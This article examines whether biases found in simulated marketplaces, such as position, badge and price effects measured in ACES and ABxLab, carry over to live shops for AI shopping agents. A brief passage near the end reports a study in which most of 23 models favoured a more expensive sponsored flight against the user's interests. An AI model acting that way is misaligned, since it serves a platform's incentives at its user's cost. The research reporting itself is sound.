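# Ecological validity of simulated marketplaces in studies of AI shopping agents

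## What a simulated marketplace measures and what it leaves out

An AI shopping agent is a language model with tools that let it view shop pages or product data and select or buy a product for a user. The user writes a short request, and the agent opens a browser, visits a retailer, searches, compares the listings and puts something in the cart. Columbia Business School, where two professors study these agents, similarly defines them as systems that browse, compare and purchase online for a person.

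Much of what researchers know about how AI shopping agents choose products comes from simulated marketplaces, or sandboxes, which are mock shops that researchers control and where no real purchase takes place. Agents in these shops show strong biases, for example towards products in certain positions on the page. It is less clear whether they behave the same way in a live shop, meaning a retailer's actual website or product feed, which is open to the public and changes over time. This is a question of ecological validity, or how far a result from an artificial setting holds in the setting researchers want to describe. Some researchers expect the biases to carry over, some do not, and others hope to build sandboxes that are more like live shops.

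### Why researchers use mock shops

Purchase records from a live online shop seldom show what caused the purchases. Suppose an agent nearly always buys the stapler at the top of the page. It may choose that stapler because of its position. But retailers also tend to put popular, well-reviewed goods first, so the agent might have chosen the same stapler at the bottom of the page.

In a mock shop, the researcher can shuffle the listings at random before every trial, so that over many trials each product appears about equally often in every position. The researcher can also randomize prices, ratings and badges (labels the shop puts on listings, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick"). If the agent still chooses products in the top row more often, their position must be the reason, because nothing else differs systematically between the rows. This is called a position effect, a change in a product's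 chance of being chosen or inspected that comes only from where the shop lists it.

Live sites pose another difficulty, which *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out in proposing a benchmark for merchants. When an agent fails on a live site, the failure alone does not show whether the agent was at fault or the site blocked it or left out information. The paper also sorts earlier tests of web agents by where they take place. WebShop and WebArena use simulated or copied websites, while WebVoyager and DeepShop use live ones. These tests mostly score whether the agent completes a task, whereas market simulations are meant to find out what agents choose when no answer is plainly correct.

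### One session in ACES

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a market simulation named ACES, the Agentic e-CommercE Simulator. It pairs a mock storefront with an agent made up of a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and software to operate a browser. The main 2025 experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues presented a later version of the study with the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

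In each session, the agent opens the mock shop and searches for a category, such as staplers. The shop returns eight listings in a grid of two rows and four columns, and the software captures a screenshot of the grid. The model receives the screenshot and a generic prompt to buy a good product of that kind, with no stated preferences. In ACES, the prompt tells the model to act as a personal shopping assistant and choose one product that would suit a typical person. The model writes out its reasons, including any assumptions about the user, and selects a product with an "add to cart" function, which ends the session.

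The eight listings form the choice set, the products the agent chooses from in one trial. The grid shows everything the agent can find out about them, including the title, price, average rating, number of reviews and any badge. The listings have no product pages, so the agent cannot read longer descriptions or the text of buyers' reviews.

The listings come from Amazon. Allouah and colleagues picked eight products in each of eight categories, among them toothpaste, mousepads and washing machines, and then altered the details. For each category they generated 500 versions of the page, with these random changes:

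- They shuffled the positions of all eight products.
- They put a "Sponsored" badge on one to four listings and an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others. A listing with neither badge received a scarcity notice, such as "Only 3 Remaining".
- They multiplied each price by a random factor, which in about two cases out of three lay between 0.74 and 1.35.
- They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars. A product with 4.5 stars on Amazon could therefore appear with anything from 4.1 to 4.9.
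- They multiplied the number of reviews by a factor that varied much more widely, in about two cases out of three between 0.37 and 2.7.

The changes had to be large enough to sway a choice, yet small enough that the page still resembled the original range of goods.

Allouah and colleagues deliberately left out longer navigation. Agents at the time often failed at web tasks with many steps, and a trial that goes wrong because the agent scrolls badly doesn't show which product it would have chosen. How much to leave out is a design choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents two product pages in separate browser tabs and had them choose one. ACES can also run with a headless interface, in which the agent receives the product data as structured text instead of a web page.

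### From choices to probabilities

Each trial yields one choice out of eight. To turn several thousand of these into estimates, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among a limited number of alternatives. It gives every product in every trial a score, known as its utility:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \cdot x_{ij} + \beta_{\text{badge}} \cdot b_{ij} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{reviews}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

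Here *i* is the trial and *j* is the product. The term *x* gives the row and column of the listing, and *b* gives its badges. Each β is a weight that the researchers estimate from the choices. The term θ covers whatever makes a product attractive or unattractive in every trial, such as its brand, and ε is random noise.

If *V* is the score without the noise, the chance that the agent chooses product *j* is

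$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Each of the eight products has a positive weight, equal to the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. A product's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all eight weights.

The position coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 can serve as an example. The top row has a coefficient of 1.224 and the bottom row counts as zero. Columns 1, 2 and 3 have −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416, and column 4 counts as zero. Now imagine a page with eight identical products, so that everything in the formula except position cancels out. The product at the bottom right has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. The product in the top row and second column has a score of 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781 and a weight of about 5.94. All eight weights add up to about 22.02. The chance of selection is therefore 1 / 22.02, or 4.5%, at the bottom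 right, and 5.94 / 22.02, or 27%, in the top row and second column. The same calculation for the whole grid gives:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

An agent unaffected by position would choose each product 12.5% of the time. The best and worst places in the table differ by more than 23 percentage points (pp). A change from 10% to 15%, for example, is 5 pp.

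When the products on a page are unequal, the same coefficient can change their chances of selection by very different numbers of percentage points. A coefficient of 1.224 multiplies the odds of selection by about 3.4. If the other products' scores stay the same, a product with a 10% chance in the bottom row would have about a 27% chance in the top row, while one with a 1% chance would rise to about 3%.

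The conditional logit model also assumes that the ratio between two products' chances of being chosen does not depend on what else is on the page. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), which uses the same family of models, notes that it can be restrictive. If the shop adds a second red stapler almost identical to the first, one would expect it to take sales mainly from the first, but in the model it takes them from all the staplers in proportion to their shares.

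### Ecological, internal and external validity

Internal validity concerns whether a causal conclusion is sound within the study. The case for ACES's internal validity is strong because random shuffling rules out most other explanations of why an agent picks a top-row product. External validity concerns whether the conclusion generalises or, in the standard definition quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes".

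*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses a similar division into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. This division fits shopping agents fairly well if the language models and their prompts count as the population. The treatment is then a change of price, position or badge, and the context is the shop. The outcome differs too, because ACES records a declared choice whereas a retailer records a paid order.

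Ecological validity, in its usual modern sense, is narrower than external validity because it concerns only whether a result generalises to the setting where the behaviour ordinarily occurs. A study can therefore have some external validity without ecological validity. For example, a position effect might recur with ten models in five sandboxes but not appear on any retailer's website. Conversely, a result from one live shop may describe that shop accurately and hold nowhere else.

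The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity," used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of judging a person's age, where the ecological validity of a visible cue is its correlation with the person's actual age. By analogy, the ecological validity of a star rating would be its correlation with the quality of the product. In this sense, the term describes the rating, not whether an experiment resembles ordinary shopping.

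Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace the modern usage of "ecological validity" partly to a confusion with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. Under representative design, researchers first specify the conditions to which they want to generalise, then sample stimuli, tasks and situations from them, much as a pollster samples voters. Brunswik contrasted this with systematic design, where the experimenter varies a few hand-picked factors. *Keep it real* summarises the objection to systematic design, which is that it tends to impose unnatural relationships among those factors.

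ACES uses a systematic design, varying price, rating, review count and position separately, although they often go together in a live shop. This lets the researchers tell their effects apart, but some pages show combinations a retailer would rarely display, such as a poorly rated product with an "Overall Pick" badge.

Holleman and colleagues would rather researchers name the specific context they are interested in than call for more ecological validity in general. This advice seems sound for shopping agents, because "real shopping" covers many settings. Looking for toothpaste on a large marketplace through a browser is different from ordering a washing machine through a product feed, and a sandbox might model one well and the other poorly.

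### Direction, ordering and size

A sandbox result transfers if it also holds in a live shop, and it can transfer in direction, in the ordering of models or in size. The direction transfers if a bias has the same sign in both places. For example, if products in the top row gain in the sandbox, they also gain in the live shop, by whatever amount. The ordering transfers if the models keep their ranks. In the 2025 ACES experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest top-row coefficient and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest, and the same would have to be true in a live shop. The size transfers if the effect is about as large in both places, so that a rise from 4.5% to 27% in the sandbox would mean a similar rise at a retailer.

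If the effect sizes transfer for every model, so do the directions and the ordering. Otherwise, the directions can transfer without the ordering, or the reverse. Every model might favour the top row of a live shop while their ranks change, or the ranks might stay the same while one model's weak preference becomes a weak aversion. *Elements of External Validity* likewise treats "sign-generalization" and "effect-generalization" separately, with different statistical methods for each.

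A user comparing two agents may only need to know which is less biased, but a seller deciding how much to pay for a better position needs to know the size of the position effect, and would have to specify the unit. As the example of the 10% and the 1% product showed, a coefficient might transfer exactly to a live page while the change in percentage points does not, if the live page offers more alternatives or a stronger rival.

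Results from a simulated marketplace would still have some uses if they did not transfer to real ones. *Validity*, a chapter on trial design, warns that judging a trial only by whether its result holds elsewhere both overstates and understates its value. A simulated estimate that is wrong for a given retailer may still indicate which page features to vary in a test there.

### What the sandbox omits

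Allouah and colleagues list many of the gaps in ACES in their slides about the study. The agent does not read reviews, go back and forth between products or look through several pages. It states an intention without clicking on the product, and it knows nothing about the individual user. The table compares these and other omissions with what an agent may encounter in a live shop.

| Part of real buying | ACES, main experiments | Live shop |
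|---|---|---|
| Search over several steps | One page of eight listings | Several pages of results, with product pages and reviews to open |
| Specific requests | A generic prompt | Budgets, preferred brands, past purchases, changes of mind |
| Page structure | A fixed grid with the same details for every product | Filter menus, banners and layouts that differ between shops |
| Real retailers | A small, fixed range of products with altered details | Large, changing catalogues and sites that may restrict agents |
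| Payment | A declared choice | Checkout, delivery, possible returns and the user's own money |

When an agent searches over several steps, it first decides which listings to open (the inspection stage) and then which of the opened products to buy (the choice stage). ACES has only a choice stage because every listing is in view from the start.

Allouah and colleagues chose the generic prompt to observe what a model does before a user's preferences narrow the field. Separate tests in ACES specify a budget, a colour or a brand. *RealWorldShop* (2026) goes further by including vague requests, product bundles, urgent purchases and users who change their requirements mid-conversation, though it does not fully cover returns, promotions or price comparison across platforms. A simulated customer can also be too helpful. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*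 (2026), the simulated user knows the target product in advance and keeps steering towards it, which can rescue a poor search when an ordinary customer might not.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents often based their choices and justifications on filter menus and promotion banners, but the ACES grid has neither. According to *ShopGym* (2026), automatically generated test websites may still lack the layouts, integrations with other services and unusual cases found on working storefronts.

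## The case that biases found in sandboxes carry over to live shops

The main reason to expect the biases to carry over is that a mock shop is closer to an agent's normal working environment than a laboratory is to a person's. Human shoppers in a laboratory study know they are being watched and are away from where they normally shop. An agent receives a screenshot or a block of text and replies with text and function calls, whether the page comes from a retailer or a research server.

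Allouah and colleagues designed ACES to resemble agents already in use, and gave the model no extra software to help it choose. Two models from their early tests powered commercial agents: GPT-4o powered OpenAI's Operator, and Gemini 2.0 Flash powered Google's Project Mariner. Researchers can thus test the same model in the sandbox that shops for customers, whereas those who study human shoppers in a laboratory usually have to recruit people who resemble the customers.

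The biases may also come more from the model than from the page. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, ACES researcher Yash Kanoria attributes much of this behaviour to post-training, the stage in which developers adjust how a trained model responds, and thinks it is largely outside the developers' control. If that is right, a model should show the same biases wherever it is used, including on a retailer's website.

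ACES leaves out navigation to isolate the step in which the agent picks one product from several. Every purchase includes this step, so a clean estimate of how the agent chooses should be useful whatever came before it.

### What the agents preferred in 2025

The estimates are based on 3,756 choices by Claude Sonnet 4, 3,931 by GPT-4.1 and 3,953 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, out of a possible 4,000 for each model.

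To turn a coefficient into a probability, take a product with a chance *p* of selection and change one of its features by Δ. If the feature has the coefficient β and nothing else on the page changes, the new chance is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.897, and *e*^1.897 is about 6.67. The badge therefore raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 0.667 / (0.9 + 0.667), or about 43%. The table applies the formula to the other features.

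| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add a scarcity notice | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Double the number of reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
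| Cut the price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

All three models favoured the top row, the "Overall Pick" badge, lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, and all three avoided sponsored products. The scarcity notice had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. The models favoured different columns. Columbia Business School says GPT-4.1 leaned left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right. On a page of eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time, three times as often as chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the product in its favoured position, the third column of the top row, about 20% of the time.

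Allouah and colleagues also convert each effect into the price increase a seller could make without losing sales. Moving to the top row was worth an increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% with GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" badge was worth 92%, 65% and 138% respectively. The larger figures need some caution because the random factor doubled a price in only about one case in a hundred, so estimates of such large increases depend heavily on the formula having the right shape.

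### The comparison with human shoppers

A price elasticity is the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%. For a product with a small market share, the price coefficient in the model roughly equals the elasticity, which is therefore about −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues describe these values as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers choosing among individual brands and products. They add that in earlier studies of online shopping, position and badges also influenced people.

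This agreement is some evidence in the sandbox's favor, since a sandbox that produced elasticities of −0.1 or −30 would be hard to take seriously as a model of any market. But it doesn't show that an agent would behave the same way in a live shop, because it compares an agent in a sandbox with a person elsewhere. The agreement also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told the agent that the user was price sensitive, the coefficients on the same mock page became −5.6, −9.2 and −6.6. Allouah and colleagues make only modest use of the comparison. They ran no human baseline, and they point out that the models differ so much from each other that most or all of them must differ considerably from people in the size of their responses.

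### Replacing the page with a list

Perhaps the position effects came from the way the models read screenshots. Allouah and colleagues had some evidence on this from simpler tests, which used eight products that were identical except in one respect. When one product was 10% cheaper, the three models failed to choose it in between 0% and 1.2% of trials. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. When models failed these tests, they sometimes took all the products to be the same, and sometimes noticed the difference but dismissed it as trivial or as a display error.

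Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without images, using the headless interface to give the agent a ranked text list of the products with the same random variations. They ran 500 trials per category with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only 100 with Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was slow.

Position still affected which product the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4's preference declined fairly steadily down the list, and the odds of selection were 7.5 times higher in first place than in last. Among eight identical products, the first would have a 30% chance of being chosen and the last a 4% chance. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, which multiplied the odds by 2.9, but its preferences rose and fell further down, with small peaks at third and fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred third place, which doubled the odds, and its preference for first was too weak to distinguish from chance.

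The badges' effects were in the same direction as before but often very different in size. The next table again starts from a product with a 10% chance of selection, and gives the figure for the page before each slash and the figure for the list after it.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% / 58.4% | 19.9% / 55.6% | 42.6% / 72.7% |
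| Add a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% / 5.4% | 8.0% / 1.8% | 7.9% / 8.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% / 22.7% | 20.3% / 25.7% | 16.0% / 16.4% |

The result is good evidence that the biases do not come only from reading screenshots. It is also the best available evidence on whether their sizes hold when the interface changes, and the sizes change considerably. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 14 pp on the page and 48 pp in the list. The models' ranking is only partly stable. Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference for the top in both versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash the weakest. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's penalty for sponsored products was narrowly the largest on the page and the smallest in the list, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

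One possible reason for the differences is that the models overlooked details on the page, which may have weakened some of the effects there. Claude Sonnet 4 most often missed the better rating in a screenshot, and its response to ratings grew the most when it received them as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash never missed the better rating, and its response hardly changed. Three models are too few to establish the link.

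The instructions changed along with the interface. The page version asked the agent to explain its reasoning before choosing, while the list version required it to give the product's number first and a brief reason afterwards. The exact wording of the prompt is also uncertain, because a version in the researchers' slides tells the agent to consider "any special tags or offers" and the one in the paper does not. An agent following that instruction would pay more attention to badges.

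### Telling the agent to ignore position

If telling an agent to avoid a bias were enough to remove it, developers could fix it with one line in the prompt, and it might never appear in a live shop. Allouah and colleagues therefore added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they also told the agent that the user was price sensitive.

The table gives the factor by which the best position multiplied the odds of selection, comparing the top row with the bottom row on the page and first place with last in the list. A value of 1 means no advantage.

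| Model and interface | Default prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, page | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, list | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, page | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, list | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, page | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, list | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The instruction to ignore position had surprisingly little effect. Allouah and colleagues describe the change for Claude Sonnet 4 on the page as not statistically significant. The top-row coefficient in their table fell by about three standard errors, but most of the advantage remained.

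Mentioning that the user was price-sensitive had a larger effect, which varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 still clearly preferred the first place in the list, enough to raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 26%. GPT-4.1 lost almost all of its preference for the first place, though it still avoided the sixth. On the page, GPT-4.1 continued to favour the top row, while Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to a slight preference for the bottom one. A stated preference can therefore nearly remove some position effects, but others persist or change.

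The effect of the "Overall Pick" badge was less robust. Once price mattered to the user, the badge's coefficient on the page fell from 1.009 to −0.010 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.786 to 0.089 for GPT-4.1, so it had practically no effect on these models. Gemini 2.5 Flash retained a small part of its preference. The effect in the list also shrank sharply for all three models. Many people who shop with an agent will say something about what they can afford, so the 20–43% in the first table probably describes the badge's influence on a rather unusual customer who states no wishes.

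### Repeating the experiment later and with newer models

Allouah and colleagues first ran the page experiment in early August 2025 and repeated it in late September. The top-row coefficients of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, although the model's name stayed the same. With the new coefficient, the top row would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 18%, compared with 13.5% under the old one.

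Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, and the newest version covers Claude Opus 4.5 and other newer models. They report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product but still have position biases, including in the text-only interface. They again find that agents avoid sponsored products and favour those with the platform's endorsement, as well as cheaper, better-rated and more frequently reviewed ones.

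The conclusion about position has become more cautious. In 2025 all three main models favoured the top row, which suggested a rule sellers could rely on. According to the revised paper, position effects vary so much between providers and versions that no position on the page is best for every agent. Kanoria told The Innovator much the same after looking at four generations of models and finding no pattern that let the researchers predict the next one. The price, rating and badge effects have therefore kept the same direction across models more consistently than any position effect has.

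### How far robustness supports transfer

The argument from robustness is that a bias that persists through several changes to an experiment is unlikely to depend on any one detail of it. If a product's position affects an agent's choice in both a screenshot and a list, with and without a warning, it should also affect the choice on a retailer's website.

Comparing experiments works best when they differ in many ways, because they are then unlikely to share the same flaw. But the same team built both ACES interfaces, which offer the same eight products in each category with the same random variations. Both also show the agent everything at once. If this changes how much agents rely on position, the error would affect both versions, and comparing them would not reveal it.

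Work by other teams is more helpful. Cherep and colleagues built a separate test shop and also found that agents' choices shift substantially with prices, ratings and nudges (cues that steer a choice without removing any option). Their result supports the general finding that these features sway agents, but it also comes from a sandbox.

The choice of models may matter more than the interface. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because users would find them too slow. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, report from 7,000 sessions with five models that position affects the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. The 2025 estimates could therefore overstate the bias of an agent that reasons for longer.

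In both interfaces, a better position raises a product's chance of being chosen and a "Sponsored" badge lowers it, but whether an advertisement helps the seller depends on the sizes of these effects. On many sites, a seller who buys an advertisement gets both the better position and the badge. Suppose this moves a product with a 10% chance of being chosen from the bottom to the top. The coefficients for GPT-4.1 imply that the chance rises to about 20% on the mock page, where the position outweighs the badge, and falls to about 5% in the text list, where the badge outweighs the position.

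Even the aversion to sponsored products may not hold in every setting. *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a Princeton and University of Washington study in which agents booked flights while the platform's incentives conflicted with the user's interests. Of 23 models, 15 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. In ACES, by contrast, "Sponsored" is only a label, and the agent has no incentive to serve the advertiser. A live shop that runs its own agent might give it that incentive.

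Kanoria's advice allows for this uncertainty. Kanoria told The Innovator that sellers should use AI tools and collections of typical customer requests to improve their listings, and then run A/B tests "on the ground", showing different versions to real traffic and comparing the results.

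## The case that sandbox estimates do not predict real purchases

Sceptics accept that badges and positions swayed the agents in these tests, but argue that the size of the effect depends on which products the experimenter puts side by side. An agent choosing between two nearly identical pairs of headphones has little to distinguish them except a badge or the order in which it saw them. If one pair is clearly better, the same badge may make no difference. A sandbox estimate would then describe the effect in one experimenter's choice set, which differs from the sets a retailer offers.

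Some researchers already use such estimates to predict markets. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market with AI buyers and takes the size of one position effect from ACES. In that model, the advantage of a top position adds up to 1.30 units of utility, while differences in quality and price span only about 0.15. If the effect is much smaller in a live shop, position would not dominate the agents' choices as the model assumes.

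### Two tabs and a forced choice

Much of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from ABxLab (Agent Behavior eXperiments), software that changes web pages before an agent sees them. Cherep and colleagues used it on a mock shop called OneStopMarket and ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models.

In each trial, the agent has two product pages open in separate browser tabs and must add the better product to the cart. It receives the visible part of each page as text, without images, and can click, scroll and switch tabs. It writes out its reasoning and keeps notes on what it has seen. The trial ends when the agent adds a product to the cart or has taken ten actions.

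The researchers use 50 pairs of products, with both products in a pair from the same category. In the ordinary pairs, the ratings differ by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive product costs at most 50% more than the other. The researchers add one of ten short nudges below a product's title, such as a statement that it is a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. They test every pair with each nudge on one product, on the other, and on neither, for a total of 1,500 trials per model.

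Cherep and colleagues then repeated the experiment with more closely matched products. They first selected new pairs in which both products had the same rating. Then they kept those pairs and made the prices on the pages equal too.

Each effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's chances of choosing the two products in a pair. With an effect of 50 percentage points, for example, the agent would choose the nudged product 75% of the time and the other 25%.

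### How matching the products changes the result

For six of the models, the table shows the average effect of the nudges and the effect of a lower price. All figures are in percentage points and date from 2025.

| Model | Nudge, ordinary pairs | Nudge, same rating | Nudge, same rating and price | Lower price, ordinary pairs | Lower price, same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
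| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |

The same ten nudges had four times the effect on GPT-5 when ratings and prices were equal. For 15 of the 17 models, nudges had a larger effect in these fully matched pairs than in ordinary ones. A lower price also had a larger effect on most models when ratings were equal. Llama 4 Maverick took the cheaper product about 97% of the time (a price effect of 93.2 pp). Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the cheaper product instead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

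Moving from ordinary pairs to pairs with the same rating also changed the products, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of equal ratings. The next comparison kept the same products and equalized only their prices, and GPT-5's nudge effect still rose from 21.7 to 53.3 percentage points.

Matching also changes how the models rank. In the ordinary pairs, nudges moved Gemini 2.5 Flash about four times as much as o3. In the fully matched pairs, they moved o3 more than Gemini. Someone looking for the agent least affected by nudges would therefore pick a different one depending on which pairs they tested. A similar problem has appeared in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe work in which switching between two supposedly equivalent versions of a task changed both the scores of the learning methods and their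 ranking.

Adding a third product also changes the results. In a smaller test with 20 sets of three products, GPT-5 disfavoured the first product in the list by 30.8 pp, whereas with pairs it had favoured the first product it viewed by 16.7 pp. The effect of having the best rating rose from 61.8 to 90.9 pp. These measures only approximate the ones for pairs, and the test had 800 trials per model, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the change of sign in the position effect.

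### Why close matches make a cue look stronger

Part of the increase arises because, in a logit model, the same coefficient shifts the percentages more when the products are evenly matched. If two products are equal and a nudge adds one point of utility, the agent chooses the first product 73% of the time when it carries the nudge and 27% of the time when its rival does, a gap of 46 pp. If the first product is so much better that the agent would choose it 95% of the time without any nudge, the same nudge produces shares of 98% and 88%, a gap of only 10 pp.

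The weights also seem to depend on the choice set. If they didn't, researchers could estimate the nudge's coefficient in a sandbox and calculate its effect for any page. Some of the clearest evidence for this dependence comes from ACES.

Allouah and colleagues also ran their simple test with one of eight otherwise identical products discounted by only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper product 99.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 99% and GPT-4.1 about 91%. But the coefficients from the main ACES experiment, where everything on the page varied, predict that a 1% discount would hardly affect Claude Sonnet 4's choices. It would choose the cheaper product about 13% of the time on average, and about 27% even in the best position on the page.

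In the main experiment, the top row appears to affect Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as a large price cut. Yet when products are otherwise identical, a 1% discount outweighs any position. No fixed trade-off between position and price fits both results.

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents roughly follow a sequence of rules. They go by the rating if it differs, by the price if the ratings are equal, and by the nudge if both are equal. In the ordinary pairs, 14 of the 17 models favoured the higher-rated product by more than 30 percentage points. The size of a difference seemed to matter less than which product had the advantage. Once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further changed the agents' choices only modestly. However, the full sequence was hard to find in the agents' written reasoning. A strict version of it cannot be right, because nudges changed several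 models' choices even in the ordinary pairs.

If agents weigh features smoothly, a good estimate of the weights might carry over from a sandbox to a live shop. But if they use the nudge mainly to break ties, its effect in the live shop depends on how often products tie there, which researchers cannot learn from a sandbox.

### Measuring a cue by the price it can offset

An agent that nearly always picks the product with a badge might still choose a slightly cheaper one without it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested this with 113,472 trials on seven models. They showed a model two matched products, one with an extra sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The increase at that point indicates how much the sentence is worth to the model.

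Six of the sentences and framings tested each won at least 95% of GPT-4o's choices between equally priced products, but the price increases they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The scarcity notice won 95% of these choices but could offset only a 1.6% increase, so a rival about 2% cheaper was enough to cancel its effect. A claim that nine out of ten buyers keep the product won only 72% of them but could offset a 22.3% increase. The share of choices won at equal prices therefore ranks these two in the wrong order for a seller who wants to know which one supports a higher price.

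The effect also varied by product. One best-seller claim could offset 12.9% of the price on average, but the estimates for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to over 26%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore say that their test measures susceptibility under clean conditions and does not predict behaviour in a live shop, where a cue competes with search, reviews and navigation over several steps.

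### The comparison with people

Cherep and colleagues also tested 30 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each made 50 choices between the ordinary pairs. People favoured the first product by 4.0 pp, the higher-rated one by 5.0 pp, the cheaper one by 9.4 pp and the nudged one by 9.9 pp. Only the nudge effect was statistically significant, and it came largely from the Wirecutter recommendation. The four effects averaged about 7 pp, compared with about 13 pp for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least sensitive model, and 31 pp for Claude Sonnet 4, the most sensitive.

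Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people. The evidence for this is strong for ratings, where most models' figures were many times the human one, but weaker for nudges. In the same ordinary pairs, nine of the 17 models, including o3, had a smaller average nudge effect than the human participants.

The largest nudge effects come from the matched pairs, which have no human baseline. People might also rely more on a best-seller label when rating and price don't help them choose. With only 30 human participants, even a large effect could fail to reach significance. The participants also used a simple two-choice interface, whereas the agents had to move between tabs and keep notes.

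Sandbox estimates are hard to compare with figures from actual sales. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which estimated that an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. That figure is a percentage change in the sales of products with many competitors, so it cannot be compared directly with a sandbox estimate of the gap between two products. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on causes comes "at some expense of ecological breadth". Real choice sets are larger and more varied, and include images, which limits how directly the sandbox estimates transfer.

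### The top row and the second tab

Position affected choices differently in ACES and ABxLab, which suggests that models have no general preference for whatever comes first. In ACES, the three main models favoured the top row. In ABxLab, with ratings and prices matched, order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, and 12 of these favoured the product they viewed second. The exception, GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the first product it viewed about 96% of the time.

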